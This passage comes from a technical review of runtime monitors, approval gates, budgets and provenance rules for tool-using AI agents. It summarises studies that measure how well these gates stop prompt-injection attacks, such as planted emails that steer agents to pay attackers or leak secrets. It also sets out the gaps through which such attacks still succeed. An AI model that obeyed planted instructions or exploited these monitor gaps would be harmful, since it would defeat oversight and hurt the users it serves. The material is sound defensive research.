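|---|---|
| Pay the caterer's account on file | The monitor allows it once |
| Pay the new account that the attacker added to the email | The root policy forbids it, and the monitor doesn't ask the user |
| Pay the caterer a second time, for a small damage fee | The payment exceeds the ceiling, so the user decides |

If the user approves the damage fee, the approval covers only that payment, and an identical one would need new approval. A user can also request a wider rule for the rest of the task. The model then drafts the rule from the user's words, the checker compares it with the root policy, and the user confirms the final version.

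The next table compares these results with those of CaMeL, a fixed-plan design, and FIDES. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy it is and here asks the user to approve or reject calls that break its rules. An ideal reviewer rejects every request that names the attacker's target and approves the rest.

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything | Attacks that succeed with an ideal reviewer | Requests per attacked run |
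|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trident*, four models | 54–74% | 3.4–4.8% | 0% | 0.91–1.25 |
| Progent, four models | 34–69% | 7.0–41.8% | 5.8–11.9% | 1.17–3.29 |
| FIDES with approvals, two models | 37–75% | 6.0–6.5% | 0% | 1.19–1.46 |
| CaMeL, two models | 9–10% | 0% | 0% | None |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES completed 75 percent of tasks and Trident completed 64 percent. When the user approved everything, most of the attacks that succeeded against Trident were in tasks where the agent gets its instructions from outside content, because the attacker's request looks like another part of the task.

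The hand-written root policies contributed little in this test. When generic ones replaced them, GPT-4.1's task completion rate under attack fell from 54.2 to 52.5 percent, and the attack success rate with every request approved rose from 4.1 to 5.8 percent. A root policy can also have gaps. On AgentDojo, one attack succeeded even with an ideal reviewer because its goal was to make the agent visit a web page, and the root policy allowed visits to any page.

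### Policies in a proof language

Even a good policy fails if the software applies it incorrectly. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, address this with Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard combines permits, requirements and prohibitions as follows:

allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check fails to run)

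In one example, a customer of an online shop exchanges an item, and a planted instruction tells the agent to use an attacker's gift card. The policy requires the card to be on the customer's account and the customer to have confirmed this exact exchange. LeanGuard blocks the call, and the agent asks the customer before trying again. Text in a tool result doesn't count as evidence that the customer has agreed.

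The proof guarantees that the software allows a call only when the written rules permit it, but not that the rules match what the company wants. A language model drafted the rules from the company's policy text, and people reviewed and corrected them, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. The guarantee also assumes that the facts the software supplies to the rules are correct.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They ran five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks each. An explained denial names the broken rule and gives a hint, while a bare denial only reports that the call didn't run.

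| | No guard | Explained denials | Bare denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Change from no guard | – | −1.8 points (p = 0.21) | −3.8 points (p = 0.007) |
| Calls blocked | – | 719 | 983 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 48 of 526 | 34 of 620 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the guard had no effect on task success. Bare denials clearly reduced task success, while the smaller drop with explanations could be due to chance. This doesn't establish that explanations improve task success, because directly comparing the two kinds of denial gives p = 0.13. With the largest model, task success was lower with explanations (71.2 percent) than with bare denials (75.9 percent). The evidence that explanations help agents correct a denied action is stronger (p = 0.02), though they did so in only 9 percent of cases.

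Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2 percent), and with it they made none. The guard blocked 1,702 calls, but that count greatly overstates the harm prevented because it comes from twice as many runs and includes repeated attempts and malformed calls. Of the blocked calls, 338 were attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

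Permissions that are too narrow can also block legitimate work, as a second test showed. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard ran with permission to read data but not to change it. The success rate of attacks in which the user's own request was malicious fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. But the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mostly because those tasks needed to change data. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, the legitimate completion rate stayed at about 75 percent.

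### Approving a tool or an exact call

If a task needs confirmation, the monitor needs a rule for what the confirmation permits. Dongol analyses an agent that reads emails and sends replies that the user, Alice, has approved. In one version, Alice's approval permits the next use of the email tool with any content, while in the other it permits only the exact reply she approved. Suppose an email tells the agent to send Alice's private data, and the agent tries to do so after she has approved her reply but before the reply is sent. The first version would allow the private data to be sent, and the second would block it.

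| What the approval covers | Message with private data | Alice's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The next use of the email tool | Goes out | The monitor blocks it, because the approval is used up |
| The exact reply | The monitor blocks it | Goes out |

Approving the tool therefore leaks the data and also stops the reply that Alice wanted to send. Approving the exact call prevents both problems. Dongol proves that approving exact calls is secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages, as long as planted instructions can only trigger emails and the agent eventually stops obeying them.

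A small leak remains if the attacker can also measure timing. If the private data is identical to Alice's reply, the monitor allows the injected call, and the reply goes out one step early. The attacker then learns that the two match. This matters most when the private data has few possible values, such as yes or no.

An exact approval has to cover what the arguments refer to as well as their wording. If the user approves a payment to "Bob", the monitor should tie the approval to one account, or the agent might pay a different Bob. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource it affects, the current state of the data and the details the user saw. Each confirmation works only once, and the user can revoke it. In the tau2-bench test, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

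Approving each call separately doesn't ensure that the calls are safe in combination. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a secret key, so carrying out both requests leaks it. The researchers observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Approvals that go stale

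An approval can be correct when the user gives it but wrong by the time the call runs. Suppose the employee has approved a $900 payment to Harbour Print, but a colleague suspends the supplier before the money moves. The gate should now stop the payment, but it should not do so just because someone corrected the supplier's phone number.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of checking for such changes at the moment a database is updated. For this payment, the three checks would work as follows.

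| Change after approval | Block if anything in the system changed | Block if the supplier's record changed | Check again that the supplier is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague suspends the supplier | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| A colleague corrects the phone number | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| The system writes an unrelated log entry | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The test used 16 operations, such as granting someone access or deleting a file, on a real database. It applied each of three methods to 1,600 harmful and 1,600 harmless changes. All three stopped every harmful update. Blocking an operation after any change in the system also stopped all of the harmless cases, and blocking it only if the record had changed stopped 80 percent of them. Checking the condition again stopped none of them. The 80 percent reflects the mix of cases, because four-fifths of the harmless changes affected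 the record itself.

The check has to be part of the update. A gate that read and checked the data, then wrote in a separate step, failed in all 1,600 harmful cases, the same as no check at all. The researchers had timed the change in these cases to fall exactly between the check and the update. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 percent of updates with this gate were unsafe.

Permissions held in another system create a similar gap. When the gate first checked permission with a separate authorisation service and then updated the database, 9.1 percent of all updates (320 of 3,520) were unsafe. One test condition had exactly 320 updates, so the update probably went through every time someone revoked permission between the two steps. With random timing, the figure was at most 0.5 percent.

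Rechecking the condition works only if the condition is complete. In one extra test, an approval to grant access expired before the update. The written condition required an approval but didn't mention expiry, so the agent granted access in all 20 trials. The record check would have caught this, because the test software marked the expiry in the record. But an approval may expire without any change to a record, so the condition has to compare the approval's expiry time with the current time.

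The record check also needs a reliable version number to compare with the current one. When Zheng and colleagues took this number from the agent's proposal, 4.9 percent of updates were unsafe, because some models wrote a number that happened to match the changed record. No updates were unsafe when the software instead used the number it had saved from its own earlier read.

The message an agent receives after a block affects whether it tries again. In another experiment, four small open models received different messages after a block in cases where no retry was safe. They tried again 48.2 percent of the time when told only that the version had changed and shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. Adding the current data reduced the rate to 26.6 percent. Also telling them that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2 percent, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6 percent.

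### The burden of confirmation

Users who have to confirm too many actions may stop reading the requests. Adam and colleagues call this alert fatigue and add that a user may not understand what a shell command will do. They did not measure either problem. The other studies here count requests or simulate the user's decisions instead of testing how carefully people review requests.

The approval burden looks different when measured per policy change than per run. Shi and colleagues report that only 6 percent of Progent's policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests a light burden. In *Trident*'s tests, which used other models on the same benchmark, Progent made 1.06 to 1.62 approval requests per attacked run. At that rate, an employee who gave the assistant 20 tasks a day would receive about 20 to 30 requests.

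Most approval requests are legitimate. On tasks that depend on outside content, only 5.7 to 8.8 percent of Trident's requests during attacks showed the attacker's call. With GPT-4.1, 100 attacked runs would produce about 91 requests, eight of them for the attacker's call. If attackers targeted only one run in 1,000 and other runs produced requests at the same rate, the user would see one malicious request among more than 11,000.

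*Trident* estimates that at most 0.6 percent of attacks would succeed if users wrongly approved one in ten of the attacker's requests. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and the actual rate could be much higher for someone who has approved thousands of harmless requests in a row.

Asking users for approval less often reduces their burden but leaves more tasks unfinished. With at most one approval per run, Trident completed 48 to 59 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 54 to 74 percent without a limit. A monitor can avoid some requests without this loss by using information it already has. Trident doesn't request approval for a call if all its inputs come from trusted sources and the root policy allows it, and AgentSpec's transfer rule allows payments to relatives without approval. An attacker could also try to tire the user with many requests. When *Trident* tested this with GPT-4.1,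 the number of requests didn't rise.

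## Budgets for money, calls and time

Permission to pay Harbour Print doesn't limit how often the office assistant may pay it. A budget adds that limit by capping the running total. The monitor records what the agent has used so far and blocks any call that would take the total past the cap. A per-call threshold applies to each amount separately, regardless of earlier calls.

Suppose the company allows at most $500 per payment and at most $1,000 a day to any one recipient. The assistant proposes three payments of $400 to Harbour Print on the same day.

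| Payment | Permission to pay this supplier | Limit of $500 per payment | Day's total if it runs | Daily budget of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $400 | Passes | Passes | $400 | Passes |
| Second, $400 | Passes | Passes | $800 | Passes |
| Third, $400 | Passes | Passes | $1,200 | Blocks |

Ray writes this rule with a separate counter for each pair of recipient k and day w. The monitor allows a payment of v under a cap of c only if:

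spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

Each new day creates a new counter that starts at zero, so the software never has to reset an old one. The day must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date could give a different one for every payment. The rule still allows $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. It also allows $10,000 a day across ten recipients, unless the company adds a budget for all payments combined.

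Staying within a budget doesn't make a call permissible. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for running long-lived agents, requires a call to pass the permission, approval and budget checks separately. The gate should block a $50 payment to a stranger if the task doesn't need it, even though the payment fits within the daily cap.

### What a budget can count

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that operate computer networks, write a run's budget as a vector with four entries:

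B = (B_tool, B_tok, B_time, B_risk)

Three of the entries limit sums over the run's calls:

Σ c(τᵢ) ≤ B_tool  Σ ℓᵢ ≤ B_tok  Σ Δtᵢ ≤ B_time

Here c(τᵢ) is the amount that tool call τᵢ counts toward the limit B_tool, ℓᵢ is the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used at step i, and Δtᵢ is the time that step takes. B_tool limits the number of calls if c(τᵢ) is 1 for every call, and the money spent on calls if c(τᵢ) is the price of the call.

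The risk entry, by contrast, requires the probability that a proposed change breaks a policy to stay below B_risk. It applies to each change separately, so it is a per-call threshold by the definition above. An agent that made 100 changes, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a violation, would have a 63 percent chance of at least one. A monitor could turn the threshold into a budget by adding up the probabilities, because the chance of at least one violation can't exceed their sum. Ray uses this fact to divide a tolerated risk evenly over a run, so a 5 percent target over 100 steps allows 0.05 percent per step.

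A rate limit is also a budget, counted per minute instead of per day. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives the example of at most ten shell commands a minute. One of the paper's sample runs also has an overall budget of 40 calls, 120 units of cost and 60 seconds.

Money budgets cover both the payments an agent makes and the bill for running its model. NEXUS, for instance, has a rule that compares a plan's estimated cost with the remaining budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents in which agents overspent on model use, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. The most expensive cost about $2,150. Khan searched specifically for such problems, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. Retry loops were the most frequent cause in a wider list of 110 entries, which also included requests for missing budget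 features.

Budgets can guarantee that a run ends, but Bilal and colleagues point out that this requires finite limits and counters that never go down. Every round of the loop must also use up some of a budget. An agent that kept producing empty plans would make no tool calls, so it would never reach a limit on calls, though a time limit would stop it.

### Reserving an amount before the call runs

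A simple counter works if calls arrive one at a time. Suppose the first $400 payment has gone through and the assistant proposes the other two at once.

1. The monitor checks the second payment. The total is $400, so the payment would raise it to $800, and the monitor allows it.
2. Before the monitor updates the total, it checks the third payment. The total is still $400, so the monitor allows this one too.
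3. Both payments run, and Harbour Print receives $1,200.

Sigdel and Baral's algorithm has this gap because it updates the budget only after the tool has run. The remedy is to check the total and reserve the amount in one operation that no other call can interrupt. The second payment then reserves $400, bringing the committed total to $800, so the third no longer fits.

Zhang separates a preflight check, which only tests whether a call would fit within the budget, from a reservation, which holds the maximum amount the call could use. After the call, the software settles the reservation according to what happened.

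| Outcome of a payment with $400 reserved | Settlement |
|---|---|
| The bank confirms a payment of $400 | Charge $400 |
| The software can establish that the payment never started | Release $400 |
| The connection fails and nobody knows whether the bank paid | Charge $400 |

In the third row, a missing reply doesn't prove that the payment failed, so releasing the money and trying again could pay the supplier twice. Zhang's design therefore charges the maximum when it has no better measurement, and it doesn't repeat the call automatically. This can leave part of the budget unused, but it keeps spending within the cap.

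Khan tested the race condition with agents that delegated work to several others in parallel. A shared counter without a lock exceeded its limit in all 30 runs. Three versions that controlled access to the budget, including an ordinary counter with a lock, stayed within the limit in all 30 runs each. One of the three used a feature of the Rust programming language that rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice. This version kept to the limit no better than the locked counter, but it prevents a programmer from forgetting the lock.

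Reservations are harder for model calls, because nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. The software has to reserve an upper bound and release the excess after the call. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average (median 2.5). Suppose each call costs $0.05 and the software reserves $0.25 for it. A $1 budget then allows only four calls at a time. Even if the calls run one after another, the software refuses the seventeenth, because only $0.20 remains. More exact estimates reduced the excess to almost nothing but took about one to two seconds per call.

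The upper bound can also be too low. Some models produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and providers charge for them. The limit on the answer's length doesn't cover these tokens, so a call can cost more than the amount reserved. Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning as the main control for these models.

An agent that hands work to another agent should also hand over part of its budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $10 could give another agent −$5 and end up with $15. The next version fixed this by requiring every amount to be finite and non-negative.

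### When an unwanted call spends the budget

A budget limits how much an agent does, but not which calls use up the budget. Dongol analyses an agent that may send one message per run and has to send the user's calendar in reply to an email. The email contains an instruction to send a private reset code. In the case called Budget Race, the agent obeys this instruction before it sends the reply. The monitor allows the message with the code, so the attacker gets the code and the budget is used up. The monitor then blocks the reply with the calendar, and the user's task fails.

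In Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads any untrusted content. This uses up the budget, so the monitor blocks every message that a planted instruction could trigger. Dongol proves that this order is secure against all planted instructions to send a message, and recommends using up budgets before untrusted content arrives. Many tasks don't allow this order. For example, an agent has to read an email before it can answer it.

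Separate budgets reduce the problem when the order can't change. With a daily cap per recipient, a payment to a stranger made on a planted instruction counts only against the stranger's cap and leaves Harbour Print's untouched. With a single cap on all payments, it would reduce the amount left for Harbour Print. Neither arrangement stops the payment to the stranger, so the permission check has to do that.

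### Controlling the cost of a whole run

Microsoft's TokenOps sets a budget for everything an agent does for one task. A monthly cap on a team's account may take effect only after the run that overspent has finished. Many existing tools set limits for an account or a user and don't track which requests belong to the same run. TokenOps attaches an identifier to the run and records every call under it, including calls by other agents that help with the task.

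In an early version of the test system, a research agent and a summarising agent shared a run with a $2 cap, but each ran in its own process and kept its own total. The run could therefore cost $4 while both agents passed their checks. Microsoft fixed this by moving the total into one shared ledger.

TokenOps has ten policies, which try to redirect a run before stopping it. In one test, the search tool returned garbled pages with the prices hidden, so the research agent kept searching. Three policies then took effect, one after another.

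| Point in the run | Response |
|---|---|
| The run has spent about 80 percent of its budget | Switch to a cheaper model and instruct the agent to answer from what it has |
| The next call could cost more than the amount left | Limit the length of its output |
| The run reaches its cap | Stop the run and refuse further calls until an operator resumes it |

By default, each process checks a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger just after the call. This avoids delaying the call, but two processes could both read $1.90, make a $0.10 call each and bring the run's total to $2.10. A strict check reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip to each one.

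In 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of runs that finished under the cap from 18 to 26. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right, and an agent that has to work from incomplete results on a cheaper model may well give more wrong answers. Microsoft acknowledges that the system can't determine whether the spending was worthwhile.

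Tight limits can also stop useful work. Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded tool calls with added faults and harmful calls, using 45 runs for each group of rules. Adding budgets and argument checks together reduced the share of tasks completed from 36 to 13 percent. It also reduced calls from 3.3 to 1.7 times the minimum needed and raised the share of harmful calls blocked from zero to 60 percent. The test doesn't show how much of each change came from the budgets.

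Sending easy work to a cheaper model, known as routing, lowers the average price of a call but doesn't limit the number of calls, so it doesn't limit what a run can cost. Suppose a large model costs $0.05 per call and a small one $0.01, and the software sends 80 percent of calls to the small one. The average price falls to 0.8 × $0.01 + 0.2 × $0.05 = $0.018, so a typical run of ten calls costs $0.18 instead of $0.50. But if the agent gets stuck and makes 10,000 calls, the run costs about $180. It would cost $100 even if every call went to the small model. A $2 cap would stop the run after about 111 calls at the average price.

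### Checking budget rules in advance

An operator with many budget rules may want to know whether the rules can ever block anything. If they can't, someone has probably made a mistake. Ray examines whether software can always answer this question before the rules go into use. A question is decidable if some program always finishes with the correct yes-or-no answer.

The question is decidable for rules like the daily cap, where each recipient has a counter that only grows and the rules compare counters only with fixed numbers. Two simplifications make this possible:

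- Once a total passes the $1,000 cap, its exact size no longer matters. The analysis can treat every larger total as $1,001, which leaves 1,002 whole-dollar values from 0 to 1,001.
- Each recipient's total affects only payments to that recipient. If the rules can block a payment in a run with thousands of recipients, they can also block one in a run with a single recipient, so the analysis needs to consider only one.

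Ray proves that this analysis needs only polynomial memory, so the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the rules. The analysis may still take a long time. For example, a cap of a billion dollars takes ten digits to write but creates about a billion possible totals. The program can examine these one at a time without storing them all.

Whether the rules ever block anything becomes undecidable if they can use two counters that have no upper limit, can go down as well as up, and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. Ray constructs rules in which each agent action advances an imitated program by one step, and the monitor blocks an action only if that program halts. Software that could always tell whether such rules ever block anything could also tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

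Refunds make a counter go down, so they fall outside the class that Ray proves decidable. Recording payments and refunds in two growing counters doesn't avoid the problem, because the rule must then compare the two counters, which can make the question undecidable. But a program can still analyse a refundable budget with a fixed cap. If the balance must stay between $0 and $1,000, it has only 1,001 whole-dollar values, and the program can check them all. The same applies to reservations that the software later releases. The difficulty arises when a policy depends on several balances without a maximum, such as the numbers of open orders and unpaid invoices.

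Even then, the gate can enforce the rules while the agent runs, because it only has to apply them to the current balances and the next call, whereas the analysis has to cover every possible run.

Refunds also remove the guarantee that a budget will eventually stop the agent. The office assistant could repeatedly pay a supplier $1,000 and receive a refund without its net spending ever exceeding the cap. A separate limit on the number of payments would end the cycle, as long as refunds don't lower the count.

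## Checks that depend on earlier steps and on where data came from

A budget tracks only the amount used so far. A monitor can recognise some harmful calls only from other facts about the past, such as which accounts the user has paid before. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which an agent makes the same three calls in two runs.

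| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Returns a supplier's invoice | Returns an email with a planted instruction to "pay the March difference" |
| `get_transactions` | Returns past payments, including some to the supplier | Returns the same past payments |
| `send_money` | Pays the supplier's account | Pays an account that appears only in the email |

Both payments can have a well-formed account number and an ordinary amount, so they pass the schema, range and pattern checks. The account numbers differ, but a check can't tell from the number alone who owns the account. If the supplier and the attacker swapped account numbers, the same call that used to pay the supplier would pay the attacker. A check that reads only the call would give the same verdict before and after the swap, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. To tell the two runs apart, a monitor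 needs to know whether the payee's account number came from the account history or from a stranger's email.

### Rules about earlier events

A temporal rule makes the verdict on a call depend on what happened before it. The rule for this example is "no transfer to a payee not seen earlier in account data". As a formula:

always, for every payee p: transfer(p) → once known_payee(p)

The arrow means "requires", and "once" means "at this step or an earlier one". The event known_payee(p) occurs when account data lists p as the sender or recipient of a past transaction. Both sides of the formula refer to the same p, so a past payment to one supplier doesn't justify a transfer to another. A monitor can apply the rule with a simple list:

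1. It starts the run with an empty list of payees.
2. When account data arrives, it adds every sender and recipient in that data.
3. When the agent proposes a transfer, it flags the call if the payee isn't on the list.

In the legitimate run, the supplier's account joins the list at the second call, so the transfer passes. In the attacked run, the attacker's account never joins the list, so the monitor flags the transfer.

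A temporal rule can also include a time limit. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allows an agent to export data only if the user consented less than 24 hours earlier. With consent at hour 0, the monitor allowed an export at hour 12 and flagged an identical export at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, it allowed another export at hour 60. The researchers wrote the log of these events themselves because the benchmarks have no timestamps. The test therefore shows that the language can express such rules, but not how much harm they would prevent.

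A programmer could write the same checks as ordinary code for each application, but people can read a formula on its own and existing software can apply it. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, a general monitor for temporal rules. On one set of 483 attacks, three monitors flagged the same 347: MonPoly, a version of it with a machine-checked proof, and an independently developed monitor. This agreement makes a programming error in the monitors unlikely, but it doesn't show that the rules are good.

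### Generic rules on recorded runs

The study first tested five generic rules. Each rule requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. Software sorted the tools into these types by looking for words such as "delete" in their names. MonPoly then checked recorded runs, not live agents.

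On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 percent) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3 percent). The runs contain no approvals, so each rule flagged every action of its type regardless of earlier steps, and a plain list of risky tool names would have done the same. The results vary widely between the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
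|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The rules catch nearly every banking attack because they flag nearly every payment, and legitimate banking tasks also involve payments.

The detection rate may overstate how well the rules identify attacks, because a run counts as detected if any of its steps triggers a rule. In 1,012 of the 1,354 detected attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. Kekatos and colleagues count these as early warnings, but a legitimate payment or email in the user's task may have triggered some of them. Blocking that step would have interrupted the user without necessarily stopping the attack. Still, the rules respond to attacks to some extent, since they fired on only 19.8 percent of the runs in which the attack failed.

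A false event in the history can affect every later verdict, whereas an error in a check on a single call affects only that call. The first version of the software, for example, treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, because "ack" is short for "acknowledge". When an agent called `invite_user_to_slack`, which contains those letters, the monitor recorded an approval and raised no more alarms for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected the list of words, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3 to 63.9 percent.

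The same five rules gave mixed results on two other benchmarks. They flagged 71.8 percent of the attacks in STAC, which are built from steps that look harmless individually. STAC has no benign runs, so it can't be used to measure the false-positive rate. In R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6 percent of unsafe records and 16.3 percent of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as misinformation or unsafe advice, which rules about the order of calls can't detect.

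### What the payee rule adds

The payee rule does depend on history. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with the generic rule about moving money on the same GPT-4o runs. They made a similar comparison for office tasks, where the generic rule flags data sent to anyone and the refined rule flags only emails to addresses that haven't appeared in a directory or contact field. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates.

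| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any movement of money | 456 of 576 (79.2%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking: transfer to an unseen payee | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Office: any data sent out | 220 of 518 (42.5%) | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Office: email to an unseen address | 203 of 518 (39.2%) | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

In banking, the payee rule dropped 5 of the 11 false alarms (45 percent) but only 53 of the 456 detections (12 percent). It therefore separates attacks from legitimate payments better than the generic rule. The office rule had a smaller effect, with two fewer false alarms and 17 fewer detections.

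The benign samples are small, and the 95 percent interval for the payee rule's false-positive rate runs from 11.5 to 43.4 percent. For a larger sample, the researchers combined 700 benign banking runs from many models and defence settings. The payee rule removed alarms from 75 of these runs and added none, which they report as significant at p = 5.3 × 10⁻²³. But the payee rule is the generic rule with an extra condition, so it can only remove alarms, and the test confirms only that it removed some. The size of the effect is more informative. The false-positive rate fell by 75 ÷ 700 = 10.7 percentage points, about half the 20-point drop for GPT-4o alone.

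It is also unclear which runs the benign set includes. Kekatos and colleagues define a benign run as one user task without an injection, and they have 25 for banking. But Ray counts only 16 banking user tasks in AgentDojo, plus nine attacker goals, which together make 25. The benign set may therefore include runs in which the user simply asked the agent to carry out an attacker's goal. If so, some of the false alarms are for payments to the attacker's account, and the false-alarm rate for everyday payments could be quite different.

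The payee rule also has to work alongside other rules. Together, the two refined rules and the remaining generic ones still flagged 24.2 percent of benign runs across all four groups of tasks, down from 29.0 percent. Detection was almost unchanged, at 69.4 percent. That false positive rate is too high for automatically blocking runs, though it may be acceptable for choosing which runs a person should review.

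Some of the payee rule's false alarms are unavoidable, because every legitimate supplier has to receive a first payment. Kekatos and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm new payees. The rule also can't catch a planted instruction to overpay a known supplier, because it doesn't check the amount.

### Trusting only answers to a lookup

A history that contains untrusted text can mislead the payee rule, because an outsider may have written something that the monitor accepts as account data. The repair is to trust a value only if it answers a lookup that the agent made:

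known_payee(p) holds if the agent earlier made lookup t, and the result of t contained p

For the banking agent, this works as follows:

1. The agent calls `get_transactions`, and the monitor records that this lookup is waiting for an answer.
2. The bank's software returns a result for that call, and the monitor matches the two.
3. The monitor adds the payees in that result to its list.
4. It ignores anything else that looks like account data, however convincing the format, because no lookup is waiting for it.

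Reading the inbox is also a call that returns an answer, so the rule has to specify which of these calls count. A request to the bank for past transactions should count, but a request for email should not.

On the recorded runs, the repaired rule flagged the same 403 attacks and six benign runs as the original. None of the planted text that Kekatos and colleagues tried made it drop an alarm. The repair helps only when someone tampers with the history, so a test on untampered runs would show no difference between the two versions.

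The repair still relies on the tool that answers, so it offers no protection if an attacker controls the bank's software or can make it appear that the agent performed a lookup. Kekatos and colleagues propose further conditions, such as accepting only contacts that existed before the session began, but they could not test these because the recorded runs lack the necessary information. A value can also lose its link to a lookup when the agent saves it to a file and reads it back, so a monitor would have to track the value's source across both steps.

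### The same action from a different source

Instructions also have a source, and a judge must use it to tell a user's request from a planted one with the same wording.

Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases built from AgentDojo tasks. Both cases in a pair contain the same tool call, the same arguments and the same two pieces of text. In the first case, the instruction that leads to the call comes from the user, and the other text comes from a tool. In the second, the sources are swapped. Under the policy, only the user can authorise an action, so only the first call is authorised. A judge that read only the call would have to give both the same risk score.

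The test measures concordance, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the unauthorised call the higher risk score. A tie counts as half, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

| Judge | Unauthorised call scored higher | Same score | Authorised call scored higher | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 | .500 |
| 3 billion parameters | 15 | 108 | 0 | .561 |
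| 7 billion parameters | 116 | 6 | 1 | .967 |

The smallest model gave both calls the same score in every pair. The 3-billion-parameter model never ranked a pair in the wrong order, and its result is statistically distinguishable from chance, but its scores didn't change with the source in 88 percent of pairs. In practice, it would treat most planted instructions like requests from the user. The largest model's scores changed with the source in nearly every pair.

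Like AUC, concordance measures only ranking, so .967 doesn't mean the largest model would block 97 percent of unauthorised calls. The test also presents the source of each text clearly, whereas in a real run an instruction may pass through several emails and summaries before the agent acts on it. Ray therefore treats the result as evidence that a model can respond to the source, not as a measure of its accuracy on real runs.

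If the software has recorded where data came from, a fixed rule can check the source without relying on a model to notice it. A model judge is more useful for interpreting what the user authorised. For example, a request to "deal with the caterer's email" gives the agent some authority to act on that email, but the rule that only the user can authorise actions doesn't determine how much.

### Memory across a session

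Harm can also develop over several requests in one session, each with its own plan. A monitor that starts afresh with every plan will miss it. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of NEXUS that remembers four things during a session:

- the sensitive items that the agent has accessed
- the permissions that it has used so far
- the number of unsafe attempts
- the total cost

They wrote 120 sessions of two to four turns. In 95 of them, the session becomes unsafe at a marked critical turn, and the other 25 are legitimate. One unsafe session goes like this:

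1. The agent reads a sensitive file.
2. It summarises the file.
3. It sends the contents to an outside web address.

The version without memory treated the third turn as an ordinary network request and allowed it. The version with memory still had the file on its list of sensitive items, so it flagged the transmission. In another session, the agent tried to delete a file three times, and NEXUS blocked each attempt. When the agent then tried to read a sensitive file, NEXUS asked the user for confirmation because of the number of unsafe attempts.

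NEXUS caught none of the 95 critical turns without memory. With memory, it caught all 95 and allowed all 25 legitimate sessions to continue. This shows that the missing information was in the earlier turns, and storing a few facts can be enough to recover it without another trained model.

The result is an upper bound on what to expect in practice, because Hossain and colleagues wrote both the sessions and the memory. They acknowledge this limit for results on their own templates, and they have not tested session memory on sessions from real use. In three kinds of unsafe session in the test, the agent leaks data across steps, gains more and more permissions, or repeats unsafe attempts, and NEXUS stores a fact suited to each. A real attacker might copy data in a form that doesn't match the list of sensitive items, or wait until a new session has cleared the memory.

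The score of zero without memory may also be too low. NEXUS's argument inspector is supposed to flag sensitive file paths, so it should have had a chance to catch the read in the second example even without memory. The published dataset's description reports an F1 of about 0.5 for the version without memory, whereas the paper reports 0. If the higher figure is right, memory still helps, but less than the paper's results suggest.

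False alarms are harder to assess. Even if the 25 legitimate sessions were a random sample of real ones, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. Longer sessions would probably cause more false alarms, because the memory keeps growing. If the office assistant reads a payroll file in the morning and emails a lunch invitation in the afternoon, a rule that flags anything sent after access to sensitive data will stop the invitation. To avoid this, the monitor would have to check whether the email contains anything from the file.

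### Policies that a gate can enforce

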